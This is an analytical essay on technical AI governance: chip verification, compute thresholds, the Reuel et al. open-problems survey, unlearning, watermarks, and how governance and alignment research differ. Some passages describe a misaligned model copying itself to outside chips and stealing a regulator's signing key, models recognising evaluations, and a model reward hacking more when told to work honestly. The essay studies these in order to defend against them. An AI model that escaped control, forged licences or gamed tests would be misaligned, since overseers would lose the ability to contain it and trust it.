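A government can already do much to regulate its own companies by ordering cloud companies to hand over their records, but rival states can't give each other such orders. Ansari argues that a treaty would depend most on counting operations on the chip, proof of training and off-switches, and that these are the least mature of the 20 mechanisms. This is slightly overstated, since the taxonomy rates two others as speculative. The main conclusion still holds, because on Ansari's scale the three treaty mechanisms all lack working prototypes.

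Ansari cites an estimate that new chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Governments would need a handful of companies to keep making nearly all advanced chips during that time, because countries that built their own factories before then could make chips without the features.

Ratings like these go out of date quickly. Ansari classed software location checks as near-term in April 2026, and NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available the next month. Ansari also wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software can recognise training that an owner has disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments partly fill that gap.

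Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, and that governments shouldn't insist on tamper-proof hardware. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, because a state that lets inspectors in has to answer for what they find. It is much less useful against smugglers, who don't expect an inspector to see the chip again.

### Declared, new and hidden chips

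Controls built into chips can't help with older chips that lack them, or with chips that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an agreement into three jobs for inspectors: watching the chips that states declare, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding any chips hidden elsewhere. They compared eight proposed agreements and found that these concentrate on declared chips.

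A lower limit on training makes declared chips more expensive to monitor because inspectors have to watch more sites, but it doesn't make any one chip harder to monitor. As a last resort, inspectors can cut a site's power. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. They are far from this degree of control today, as the smuggling of NVIDIA's chips shows.

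Hidden chips are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified hold only about three million (15%). Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The GPUs in Fleet Intelligence make up about 0.5% of the world total.

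Larger sites are easier to detect from their cooling equipment. The table shows what an observer might see at sites of three sizes, and how long each would take to reach 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the lowest and highest limits in proposals that would ban training above a set amount of compute. The times assume that each chip works as fast as Meta's did when training Llama.

| Size, measured in H100s | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
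|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four smaller sites. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

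Whether inspectors can find enough of the hidden chips therefore depends on the agreement's compute limit. If the agreement banned training above 10^27 FLOP, a site too small for satellites to recognise would need more than eight years to exceed the limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. An agreement that aims to prevent a particular ability has to lower its limit as algorithms improve. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller sites, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of enforcement to fail first.

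A state could also disguise a large site or connect several small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their figure for the smallest site that satellites reliably detect comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Tracking new chips seems a better focus for researchers than finding hidden sites, where progress may be harder. If tracking works, hidden stocks can't grow, and inspectors have to search for them only once, when the agreement begins. Regular delay checks would help by showing which registered chips had stopped replying.

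### Direct uses for alignment research

Tools for locating and limiting chips are less directly useful to alignment research than evaluations are, because the location of a model's chips and the speed of their links don't show what goals the model has learned. Two of the tools could still contribute something.

If a trusted execution environment signed the result of an alignment evaluation, an outside researcher could rely on the company's reported score without repeating the test. But the signature would not settle doubts about what such scores measure. According to Ansari, the H100's protected environment also worked on only one GPU at a time, and most leading models need more, though NVIDIA planned to extend it in later chips.

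The other is containment. If a misaligned model copied itself to chips outside its developer's control, those chips would stop working when their licences expired, unless the model could obtain new ones. This would limit the harm from an alignment failure without making the failure less likely, and researchers could use the same protection while studying models they don't yet trust.

Licences would contain a capable model only if the model couldn't defeat them. Ansari's threat analysis covers companies, non-state groups and states. A model that acts to keep itself running is another possible attacker, and GPT-6.2 Astra has already taken over a hardened simulated network without help. If a regulator kept its signing key on a computer connected to the internet, a model with similar skills might steal the key and issue its own licences. Designers should keep such keys offline and test the whole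 licensing system against the best hacking models before anyone relies on it.

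## What the 2024 and 2025 surveys list as unsolved

Researchers still can't reliably test models, check data centres or control chips, and several groups have published lists of unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., July 2024) is the broadest, with 101 example research questions.

### The survey's grid

The survey divides the field into six capacities, or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do:

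- assessment: evaluating AI systems and their effects on society;
- access: letting outsiders study systems and obtain the data and compute they need to do so;
- verification: checking claims about systems;
- security: protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse;
- operationalisation: turning principles and laws into technical procedures and standards;
- ecosystem monitoring: following how AI development and its effects change.

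It applies each of the first four capacities to four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI in real settings). For example, locating a chip counts as verification of compute, and preventing the theft of weights counts as security of models. The last two capacities apply to all the targets together. The table shows how many of the example questions fall in each category.

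| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 12 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 29 |
| Access | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Verification | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 24 |
| Security | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Operationalisation | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Ecosystem monitoring | – | – | – | – | 7 |

Each target has 22 or 23 questions. The spread is probably this even because of an effort to fill the grid, so the counts are weak evidence of which areas matter most. Operationalisation has only three questions, although regulators clearly need help with it.

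### How the authors built the list

According to an appendix, a search of two databases of academic papers for work on technical AI governance found nothing with a matching title or abstract. The search was then widened to AI governance in general, and gaps between what regulators wanted to do and what was technically possible became candidate problems.

Reuel and colleagues added the four targets after five experts criticised the first version. They refined the list through interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners, many of whom were also co-authors. They then compared the list with earlier ones of AI risks and governance problems, and found a place in the grid for every major challenge that had a technical side. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because categories as broad as "assessment" and "deployment" can include almost anything. Reuel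 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard to test it against.

Question 65, on how to make watermarks that survive deliberate attempts at removal, shows how a policy need leads to a research question. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable. The 2024 survey called such requirements "unrealizable" with the tools of the time. Developers could add a watermark to whatever their models produce, but this fails if users can remove it.

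### Tracing training data

A developer that wants to respect copyright needs to know the licence of everything it trains on. Large datasets combine many smaller ones, and the people who compile them often misstate the licences. The Data Provenance Initiative has audited many open collections of fine-tuning data, but extending this work to other data takes a lot of labour. For example, FineWeb, a collection of English training text, is 45 terabytes. Reuel and colleagues therefore ask how to collect licence information automatically.

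Even removing bad data can cause harm. The image dataset LAION-5B consists of links to pictures on the web, some of them illegal. If its maintainers delete the links to the illegal ones, anyone can find those pictures by comparing the old and new versions. Hiding the changes would prevent this but make it harder for outsiders to see how developers handle their data.

An auditor may have to work without seeing the dataset. If a model predicts a passage with unusual confidence, it may have trained on that passage, but tests based on this idea aren't reliable. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter approach that requires the developer to prove that its weights came from training on a particular dataset. The proof can miss small additions, such as the few examples needed to plant a hidden trigger in a model. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, and the developer has to show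 the auditor its data, weights and code.

Alignment researchers would especially like to know which training examples caused a certain behavior in a model, such as deceiving users. The most direct method is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and compare the results, but each attempt would cost about as much as the original training run. Cheaper methods estimate the effect without full retraining, but less accurately. One of the best, TRAK, had worked only on small models when the survey appeared.

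Since then, data tracing has become more important for preventing misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. The first of the survey's 101 questions is how to find such harmful material among trillions of tokens. Proving what a model was trained on also remains difficult, and researchers have so far shown exact reproduction only for inference.

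### Removing knowledge from a model

A developer may discover after training that a model has learned something it shouldn't know, such as private data or how to make a weapon. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove this knowledge without retraining the model from scratch.

It is hard to make a model unlearn something completely without damaging its other knowledge. A method that deletes only specific sentences leaves the model able to express the same knowledge in other words, but one that generalises further might damage harmless knowledge, so that a model made to forget a dangerous virus also gets worse at ordinary biology. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues also asked whether a model that has unlearned something in English still knows it in other languages, and how to measure whether unlearning has worked.

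A year later, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* still described the problem as "largely unsolved", because supposedly unlearned information was relatively easy to recover from a model. Under the demanding standard it proposed, the model should behave almost exactly like one that never saw the data, even after someone trains it further to recover the knowledge. A researcher could test this by giving both models the same brief training on the forbidden subject. If the model that had supposedly forgotten the subject learned it much faster, it had retained the knowledge in some form.

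In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann still listed reliable unlearning as a research priority. They consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove once a model's weights are public, so developers who can filter should do that first. But filtering can't help with models that are already trained, or with data that only later turns out to be a problem, so developers still need unlearning.

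### Open models that resist harmful modification

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, often with little data. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues asked whether developers could prevent this while letting people adapt the model for legitimate purposes. Researchers had proposed making harmful fine-tuning very expensive, or making a model unable to learn from harmful examples, but these methods were new and their robustness uncertain.

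Making harmful modifications require enough compute to deter attackers is hard. At the speed Meta achieved, one stage of the Tülu project's further training of Llama 3.1 405B would take a single H100 chip roughly 350 hours. If a defence made a harmful modification of this size take 100 times as much compute, it would need 35,000 chip-hours, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train the model. That might stop a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group. The defence would also achieve little if attackers could use an equally capable open model without it.

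The main change since 2024 is that researchers can measure the problem better. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each paper chose its own attacks and measures of success, making defences hard to compare. It introduced a shared set of tests and applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Testing many attacks matters because an attacker needs only one that works. The nine include fine-tuning in several languages and training a model to respond to jailbreaks.

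*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 open technical challenges and says that research on safety tools for open-weight models is still limited. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and conclude that society also has to prepare for misuse, because it can't rely on prevention after the weights are public.

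### Marking AI-generated content

A watermark for text works by slightly changing which words a model chooses. In one scheme that Reuel and colleagues cite, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and makes the green ones a little more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text with T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. If a text contains G green tokens, the detector calculates

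z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text with 140 green tokens out of 200 has a z-score of about 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach. If a user rewords the text so that only 110 of 200 tokens are green, the z-score falls to 1.4. About 9% of ordinary texts would score at least that high, so the score is no longer strong evidence of a watermark.

Watermarks work better in images and sound, where software can make many tiny changes that people don't notice. Forgery is another problem, since someone could imitate a company's watermark to make the company look responsible for another model's output.

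The alternatives also have weaknesses. Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content have often done badly in independent tests, and detection gets harder as models improve. It is also unclear how a detector should label a real photograph that someone has edited with AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity is developing standards for attaching signed information about a file's origin, which photographers can also use to show their pictures are genuine. But anyone can strip this information from a file.

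By 2026, the emphasis had shifted from inventing tools to getting them adopted, at least for some uses. Casper and Mindermann write that the science is comparatively mature for child safety and image-based abuse, and that the main barrier for watermarks, detectors and labelling standards is getting companies to standardise and use them. This conflicts less with the survey's pessimism than it seems to, because watermarks work best on images. It gives no reason to think that text watermarks now survive rewording. Adoption also can't solve the whole problem, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the software that adds the watermark.

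### Turning legal goals into technical standards

Legislators often state a goal, such as safety or fairness, and leave engineers to decide what it means in practice. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a consumer protection law that requires safety tests before a product goes on sale. If the tests are unreliable, the law may create a false sense of security. They found that existing standards, including those of the US standards agency NIST, offered useful principles but were often too general to check objectively whether a system complied.

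Fairness is an example of why engineers can't settle such questions alone. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, which is fair by one common measure. In group A it approves 45 people, of whom 40 repay (89%). In group B it approves 24, of whom 16 repay (67%). Approved applicants are therefore more likely to repay in group A than in group B, which is unfair by another common measure. Unless the system makes no mistakes, it generally can't satisfy both measures when the groups repay at different rates, so someone has to make a political choice between them.

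The European Commission has since decided some of the survey's questions. Its 2025 guidelines specify whether the compute that developers use for supporting work counts towards a legal threshold and how to treat low-precision arithmetic, both of which were unclear in 2024. The guidelines don't answer the survey's question of whether some other property would indicate risk better than compute does. There has been less progress on standards for testing, and the EU's Code of Practice is still vague about how much compute a test needs.

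### How other lists compare

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a much smaller area in more depth. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop and discusses four mechanisms: certificates for training and inference, checks on how chips are connected, location checks, and licences. For each, it describes how the mechanism might work and how someone could attack it, then lists open questions. There are 24 questions in all, one more than the survey lists for all of compute.

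The extra detail reveals conflicts that a broad survey can miss. For example, a location check needs a chip to answer messages from outside, but a very secure data centre may have no outside connection. O'Gara and colleagues also give more weight to timing. They favour methods that could work on existing chips over those that need a new design, because companies are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms.

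Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, have about 400 questions, both technical and institutional. They work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team and believe that AI development is on course to cause human extinction. They organise their questions by four possible futures:

- countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, then use them;
- the US government races to build advanced AI itself;
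- governments mostly leave companies alone, as they did when the authors wrote;
- rival countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

The authors favour the first and consider the other three unacceptably dangerous. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, avoid judging which policies are desirable.

Anthropic made its list by asking members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, then sorting the answers into categories. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive. Several problems on the list also appear on the governance lists. In the table, the governance versions come from Reuel and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Barnett and Scher.

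| Problem | Governance version | Alignment version (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring abilities | How to tell whether a test has missed something | Tests that track real-world impact and don't soon become too easy |
| Studying a model's internals | Whether this can reveal abilities and weaknesses that other tests miss | What reasoning led to a behaviour, and whether it can warn of a bad one |
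| Attacks on models in use | How to detect and handle hostile inputs | How to measure the real harm from jailbreaks, and how defences can adapt |
| Removing knowledge | How to remove the target and nothing else, in every language | How to match a model that never saw the data |
| Groups of AI agents | How to test them and find out which agent caused a harm | How to learn rules that prevent failures of coordination |
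| AI that does safety work | Which safety research a national project should give to AI first | How AI can help people oversee more capable AI |

The survey and Anthropic's list overlap mostly on questions about models and how people use them. None of the survey's 23 questions on compute has a counterpart on Anthropic's list. Anthropic asks how a model's "personality" affects its behaviour in new situations and how to train a model on tasks too hard for people to judge, neither of which the survey's example questions cover.

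### Missing problems and missing priorities

The survey is already becoming dated, as none of its 101 questions covers what evaluators should do when a model recognises that it is being tested. This problem, known as evaluation awareness, has since become one of the main reasons to doubt alignment evaluations, and Casper and Mindermann now include it among their priorities. They also want ways to check oversight that AI companies have handed to other AI systems, because people may struggle to understand how that oversight works.

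The survey deliberately leaves out the use of AI to defend against AI harms. Casper and Mindermann give defence more attention, including tools that find and fix software flaws faster, because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone is not enough.

The survey would also give a funder little help in choosing between problems. Its reading guide sorts them by the skills they need, so a cryptographer can use it to find suitable work but can't tell which problems are most important. Barnett and Scher mark priorities with stars, but they star about 40% of their projects, which is too many to help much. Their shorter table of 18 leading questions is more useful because it rates each question separately for every scenario. For instance, trends in the compute needed for advanced AI matter in all four scenarios, so a reader who rejects their forecast of extinction can still see why the question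 deserves attention.

Some problems also deserve priority because other tools depend on solving them. By this standard, secure keys on chips and reliable evaluations should come before most of the other questions on the survey's list. Location checks, licences and signed test results all need secure keys, and unreliable evaluations weaken every rule that depends on a test score.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a list from 2026, sorts problems by cause: experts disagree, established ways of managing risk conflict with what AI requires, or people agree on what to do but do it badly. It also names who is best placed to act on each problem, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. This helps because more research may settle a disagreement but won't make a company carry out a measure it has already accepted.

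### The limits of technical fixes

Reuel and colleagues warn that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. People who rely on technical fixes for political problems may avoid democratic oversight and create new problems. A tool for monitoring large AI projects could let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. No technical tool can give the countries that AI affects a fair say in international decisions. In a shorter summary for policymakers, Reuel and colleagues call a purely "techno-solutionist" approach unlikely to succeed.

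According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Those incidents happened for lack of incentives or accountability, which more research on the survey's questions would not have provided.

O'Gara and colleagues describe who should issue chip licences as mainly a policy question. Technical work can still give policymakers more options. Engineers could design a system that requires several governments to approve each licence, but they can't decide which governments.

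## Whether governance research and alignment research can be told apart

Governance and alignment researchers list many of the same unsolved problems about models, but only governance researchers list problems about chips. Whether they work in one field or two depends on how one defines the fields. In their 2024 survey of technical AI governance, Reuel and colleagues separate the fields by aim. They exclude research that aims to improve the safety of AI systems directly, though they call it highly relevant to governance.

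Reuel and colleagues make a broad exception for safety measures that support governance. It includes research on models that resist harmful modification, because requiring such models would give regulators another way to prevent misuse. They also ask whether preference data, the records of which answers people prefer that developers use in later training, should be representative, diverse or neutral, although this data mainly affects how well a model is aligned with its users' interests. Almost any safety research could help some regulator, so in practice the researcher's purpose decides which field the work belongs to.

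### Four tests and five cases

Aim is one of at least four ways to tell the fields apart:

- **Aim:** alignment researchers want AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and governance researchers want to help people make and enforce decisions about AI.
- **Method:** alignment researchers train models and study their behaviour and internals, and governance researchers measure and secure the things around a model, such as chips and records.
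- **User:** developers and other researchers use alignment results, and regulators, auditors and inspectors use governance results.
- **Route to lower risk:** alignment research changes the model, and governance research changes what people do with it.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) draws a distinction similar to the fourth test. It describes alignment work as making a model's bad actions rarer and less severe, and governance work as shaping incentives, standards and the authority of institutions.

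The table applies the tests to five kinds of work. In training on human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people prefer.

| Case | Aim | Method | User | Route to lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location | Governance | Governance | Governance | Governance |
| Training a model on human feedback | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Running an alignment evaluation | Either | Alignment | Both | Either |
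| Building a model organism | Either | Alignment | Both | Either |
| Reading a model's internals for an audit | Governance | Alignment | Governance | Governance |

All four tests give matching results for the chip and for human feedback, but different results for the audit, because the auditor uses a method from alignment research to help a regulator reach a decision. Reuel and colleagues count this work as governance, although in 2024 hardly anyone had tried such evaluations in practice.

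For evaluations and model organisms, only the test by method gives a single answer. The other tests depend on what people do with the result. The same bad evaluation result could lead a developer to retrain the model, which changes the model itself, and a regulator to block its release, which changes what people do with it.

### The case for one field

One argument for treating governance research and alignment research as a single field is that both involve the same experiments, done in the same institutions and often by the same people.

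Model organisms support the claim about experiments, because researchers could use the same deliberately flawed model to test both evaluations and training methods. Reuel and colleagues suggest using model organisms to check whether an evaluation detects a known flaw, while the AI Security Institute's alignment team would use them to check whether a training method removes one. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes a procedure in which a red team trains misaligned goals into a model. Other researchers, who don't know what the red team did, then apply the alignment method and measure how much of the planted behaviour remains.

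The same team organises its research around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Its main example is a training method called debate, a game designed so that honest and accurate answers win. A developer who relied on it would have to defend four claims:

- the training has taught the system to play the game well;
- the game rewards correct answers;
- the system will behave similarly after release;
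- correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A regulator deciding whether to trust the system would have to examine the same four claims.

Some alignment researchers go further and include governance in their definition of alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "forward alignment" for training and design, and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls that limit the harm from imperfectly aligned systems. The work covered by this broad definition still differs. The paper leaves backward alignment out of its analysis to keep it focused, and describes the omitted approaches as importantly different from the ones it covers. The claim about shared experiments also fails for chips, since timing a signal to a data centre has little in common with training a model by debate.

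Some prominent researchers do contribute to both governance and alignment research. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author of the governance survey, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists him as a member of the advisory board of the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for alignment research. This is weak evidence that the two are a single field, because a well-known scientist can contribute to two fields, and the survey includes a note that most of its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

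The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself is better evidence. It describes its work as "Rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance". Its research programme, set out in *Our Research Agenda*, is used to inform governments, develop international standards, and help AI companies make their models safer. In March 2025 AISI wrote that its work extends beyond assessing risks to research that improves safety. The 2024 survey puts such research outside technical AI governance, yet AISI, a government body set up to inform policy, does it alongside its evaluations.

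However, AISI is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. An institute in this position has a good reason to offer companies technical help, while an agency with enforcement powers might prefer not to work so closely with them. AISI's mixture of work may therefore reflect its lack of legal powers as much as the nature of the research.

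MIRI is harder to reconcile with the view that governance and alignment research are a single field. Its Technical Governance Team does "technical research in service of governance goals", and MIRI says the team does not focus on alignment research. In September 2026 the team nevertheless published *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report on a central alignment problem in which AI systems get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. The report reviews other people's experiments and adds none, so it shows that governance researchers need to understand alignment research, but not that the two groups do the same work.

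MIRI's history suggests that governance research and alignment research are different. In January 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research because it had become more pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time without new policies to give it longer. A MIRI employee later explained that donations had once led to alignment papers and more recently to the governance team's work, among other things. MIRI shifted its effort because it expected the two kinds of work to have different effects.

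### The case for two fields

Two fields can share experiments, staff and buildings. A toxicologist who tests a chemical for a regulator and a biologist who studies how it damages cells may both use mice, but to learn different things.

Scholars call the toxicologist's kind of work regulatory science. According to Nerlich (2014), Sheila Jasanoff used the label in a 1990 book to contrast such work with ordinary research. Todt and Luján hold that the two differ in their methods, standards and objectives. Todt et al., in *Practical Values and Uncertainty*, explain that regulators need data that will support a decision within strict limits of law, time and budget. A more accurate method may be useless to them if it takes ten years.

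An AI regulator would face similar demands. Suppose it fails any model that misbehaves in more than six of 300 test runs. If the runs are independent, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time would wrongly fail about 3% of the time, and one that misbehaves 4% of the time would wrongly pass about 4% of the time. A company whose model failed could go to court, where the regulator would have to defend these error rates and show that it had tested every company's model the same way.

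These 300 runs would tell an alignment researcher very little about why the model misbehaved. The researcher would learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as the instructions or the training data, and following up whatever looked odd. A regulator who tested one company's model this way and not another's would have trouble defending the result.

Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment in which METR gave a model the same task with different instructions. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. A regulator would conclude that a legal test has to fix its wording in advance, while an alignment researcher would want to know why the model cheated more when asked to work honestly. However, the percentages are consistent with only 20 attempts per wording,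 in which case the difference between 80% and 95% is three attempts and could easily be chance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more complete list of what an auditor needs: a reproducible process that produces traceable, defensible evidence, and criteria that are comparable across audits and hard to game. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that regulators generally leave such technical details to industry.

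A regulator has reason to keep its test tasks secret so that developers can't game the test by training models on them, whereas an alignment researcher usually wants to publish the tasks so that others can check the result.

Still, the needs of the two groups overlap more than this contrast implies. Researchers also need repeatable results. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper from the first ICML workshop on technical AI governance, recommends that AI researchers register their plans before an experiment and report negative results, so that policymakers can rely on what they read. Alignment researchers would benefit just as much. Regulators sometimes need to know causes, too. Reuel and colleagues want to find out which development decisions give a system which properties, since regulators could then set standards for development itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors choose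 their own methods, as a researcher would, although this makes it hard to keep audits comparable.

On balance, the case for two fields is stronger, because the distinction gives practical guidance. Researchers who know that a result is for a regulator should fix the procedure in advance, measure its error rates and protect the tasks from leaks. They could not infer this from knowing only that a project involves model organisms. Classifying research by who will use it is therefore the most useful of the four tests, even though many results have both kinds of user. In those cases, researchers can explore first and then write a fixed version of the procedure for the regulator.

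### What counts as alignment research

Classifying research by the researcher's aim has another weakness, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in a debate about how to separate alignment research from capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able). Ngo objected that someone could read all of a scientist's papers on how neural networks work and still not know whether they were alignment research. Funders who relied on declared motives would also favour people who say the right things. The same objections apply to the 2024 survey, where a paper on model internals can belong to governance or alignment depending on why someone wrote it.

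Ngo doesn't think effects are a better guide. Great discoveries often turn out to be useful in areas that nobody expected, and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. In his view, "alignment" and "capabilities" primarily describe AI systems and fit research badly. For research, he proposes two criteria:

- whether it concerns a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, or its average behaviour;
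- whether it tries to understand the model's internal reasoning, or only to make the model work better.

Under Ngo's criteria, research is closer to the alignment end of a spectrum if it concentrates on worst cases, internal reasoning or both. Reading a model's internals for an audit is therefore a good example of alignment research. Ordinary training on human feedback is a poor example, because it mostly improves average behaviour and requires little understanding of how the model works, yet it counts as alignment under all four tests in the table. Ngo's criteria may be good for choosing promising research, but they don't match how most people use the word "alignment".

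Researchers also disagree about what alignment is. In the ICML 2026 position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three meanings based on what people want to align and with what.

| Meaning | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The behaviour of an AI system on particular tasks | What its developers intend |
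| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them in society | A standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced future systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover |

A system can be aligned in one sense and not in another. For example, software that recommends videos may maximise clicks as its developers intended and also cause addiction, so it is reliable but bad for society. Jha and colleagues also argue that work towards one kind of alignment can set back another. Reducing a model's false statements would limit the spread of misinformation, but it could also make the model more competent and more aware of its situation, which would help a misaligned model to deceive its overseers.

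They consider the objection that such conflicts are rare in practice. They agree that some work serves several meanings at once, including filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, but they think that anyone who claims the meanings are broadly compatible needs to argue for it. This is reasonable, but anyone who claims the meanings often conflict needs to argue for that too. Their evidence shows that conflicts are possible, not that they are common, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how often models that make fewer false statements are also better able to deceive.

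How easily alignment research can be told apart from governance research depends on what "alignment" means. If it means making AI good for society, the two are hard to separate, because researchers have to study how companies and governments use AI. Work on making a model do tasks reliably is much easier to separate from governance, since developers can measure reliability on the model alone.

Jha and colleagues also warn against treating a policy goal as if it defined a scientific field. In their example, two researchers who both want to prevent people from gradually losing power to AI might change models in opposite ways. One might make models readier to contradict users who are mistaken. The other might worry that such models would give AI companies power over what people believe, and train models to contradict users less.

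Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, raises a problem for the test that classifies research by how it lowers risk. He argues that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. Developers can use an obedient AI system to write code for a dangerous one. Interpretability tools help them understand what they are building, and so build it faster. Critch expects that alignment advances will almost always speed up AI development, since a model that does what people want is also a better product. He concludes that researchers need a model of how people, companies and governments will use their work.

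One reader replied that if an obedient system does harm on someone's orders, alignment has succeeded and something else has failed. If the main danger is that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, research on obedience is still likely to help, even without a detailed forecast of who will use it. This is a good defence of the research, but in making it the reader concedes Critch's main point, that nobody can tell from the technical work alone whether it will reduce risk overall. The reply also counts against merging the fields, because it separates failures of alignment from failures in how people use aligned systems, which is roughly the distinction between alignment and governance.

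### What depends on the label

Whether research is labelled governance or alignment can determine who gets funding. In February 2026 the UK government announced that £27 million was available for alignment research through the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. By comparison, the grants that Baker and colleagues found for hardware mechanisms in 2024 totalled $4.1 million.

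To qualify, a project has to address one of two questions in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, or how to design systems that don't try. An applicant could plausibly argue that a chip licence that stops an escaped model answers the first question. That argument would be much harder to make for a location check meant to catch smugglers, however useful the check is.

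Labels also affect who reviews a paper. Jha and colleagues want large conferences to create separate tracks and groups of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. They cite *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, which gives evidence that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite their own communities. Separate groups would bring more expertise, but they could isolate the communities further and would be a poor fit for work between two fields. For example, a paper about reading a model's internals for an audit needs an interpretability expert to judge whether it explains the model correctly and an audit expert to judge whether an inspector could use the method. Counting citations between governance and alignment papers would be a better test of whether they form one field than pointing to a few shared authors.

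For people choosing a career, the division between governance and alignment research matters less at institutions that do both. In 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised a post testing models for misalignment, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and promised applicants the chance to shape both AI development and government action.

The EU AI Act draws a different line, exempting models developed and used only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) tentatively suggests that model organisms and some interpretability research could qualify, because this work is done on a small scale and usually not to improve a product. By the same reasoning, training a company's main model on human feedback would probably not qualify, although it is alignment work by all four tests. Under this reading, the exemption depends on the scale and purpose of the work,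 so calling a project "alignment" would not exempt it.

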